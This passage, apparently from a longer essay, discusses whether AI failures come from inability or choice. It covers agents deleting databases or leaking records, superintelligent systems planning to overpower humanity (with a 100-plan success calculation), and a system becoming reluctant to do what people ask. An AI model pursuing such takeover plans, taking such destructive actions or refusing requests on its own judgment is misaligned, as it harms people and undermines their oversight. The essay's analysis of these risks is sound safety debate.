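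An agent can delete a database, send out private records or transfer money with a single command, and it needs no skill to refrain from doing so. These acts will remain as easy to avoid as they are now, even if people move from giving agents one-hour jobs to month-long projects.

Ignorance can still explain some of these failures. An agent may not know that another team needs a file, or that nobody has approved a payment. This excuse also weakens as systems improve, because a more capable agent is more likely to foresee the consequences and find out who uses the file. It will remain plausible longest in cases where the harm depends on information nobody wrote down.

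Superintelligent systems are an extreme case of the same issue. Proponents of the sweeping version of the harder-tasks reply say there will always be something such systems can get wrong. One critic accepts this but doubts that it matters, because the dangerous tasks may be well within the system's ability. Perhaps a person could work out how to overpower humanity given 1,000 years to think and 100 simultaneous attempts, each with a different plan. A superintelligent system might do the same amount of thinking in hours.

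Frequent errors would offer little protection, because only one plan would have to work. If each of 100 plans had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99%. Plans from a single system would probably share some flaws, which would lower that figure.

Another critic expects mistakes almost to disappear above some level of intelligence, because a system could learn from simulations. Millions of parts in a simulation may follow the same few rules, and getting those rules right takes much less data than describing each part separately. The system could use a simulation of atoms to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, use that to model cells, and continue up to people and whole societies. The critic makes an exception for simulating a more intelligent system, which would in effect mean building it, but expects a wise system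 to recognise this danger and take its time.

The critic acknowledges that this argument assumes the world has the same structure as the simulation. An error in the model of molecules would also carry over into every model built on it. Nobody can test either side's claims on a superintelligent system, so it is hard to say how rare its mistakes would be.

The main proponent of the reply does not expect mistakes to protect people for long. A mistake might ruin a system's deliberate attempt to wipe out humanity, but that task would soon be well within its ability. Even then, the system could still cause catastrophic accidents when working at the edge of its ability, like the physics accident mentioned earlier. If it knew it could make such mistakes, it might become reluctant to do some of what people asked.

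Mistakes can become both rarer and more dangerous. If the chance of a serious error falls tenfold while the harm it does grows a hundredfold, the expected harm grows tenfold. The proponent and one of the critics agreed that developers will probably keep fixing the failures they can foresee, since this makes systems more useful, until only those that nobody can anticipate or fix remain.

Inability would be a plausible explanation for a disaster that began with an experiment nobody had tried before, but a poor one for a disaster the system caused by carrying out a plan well within its ability.
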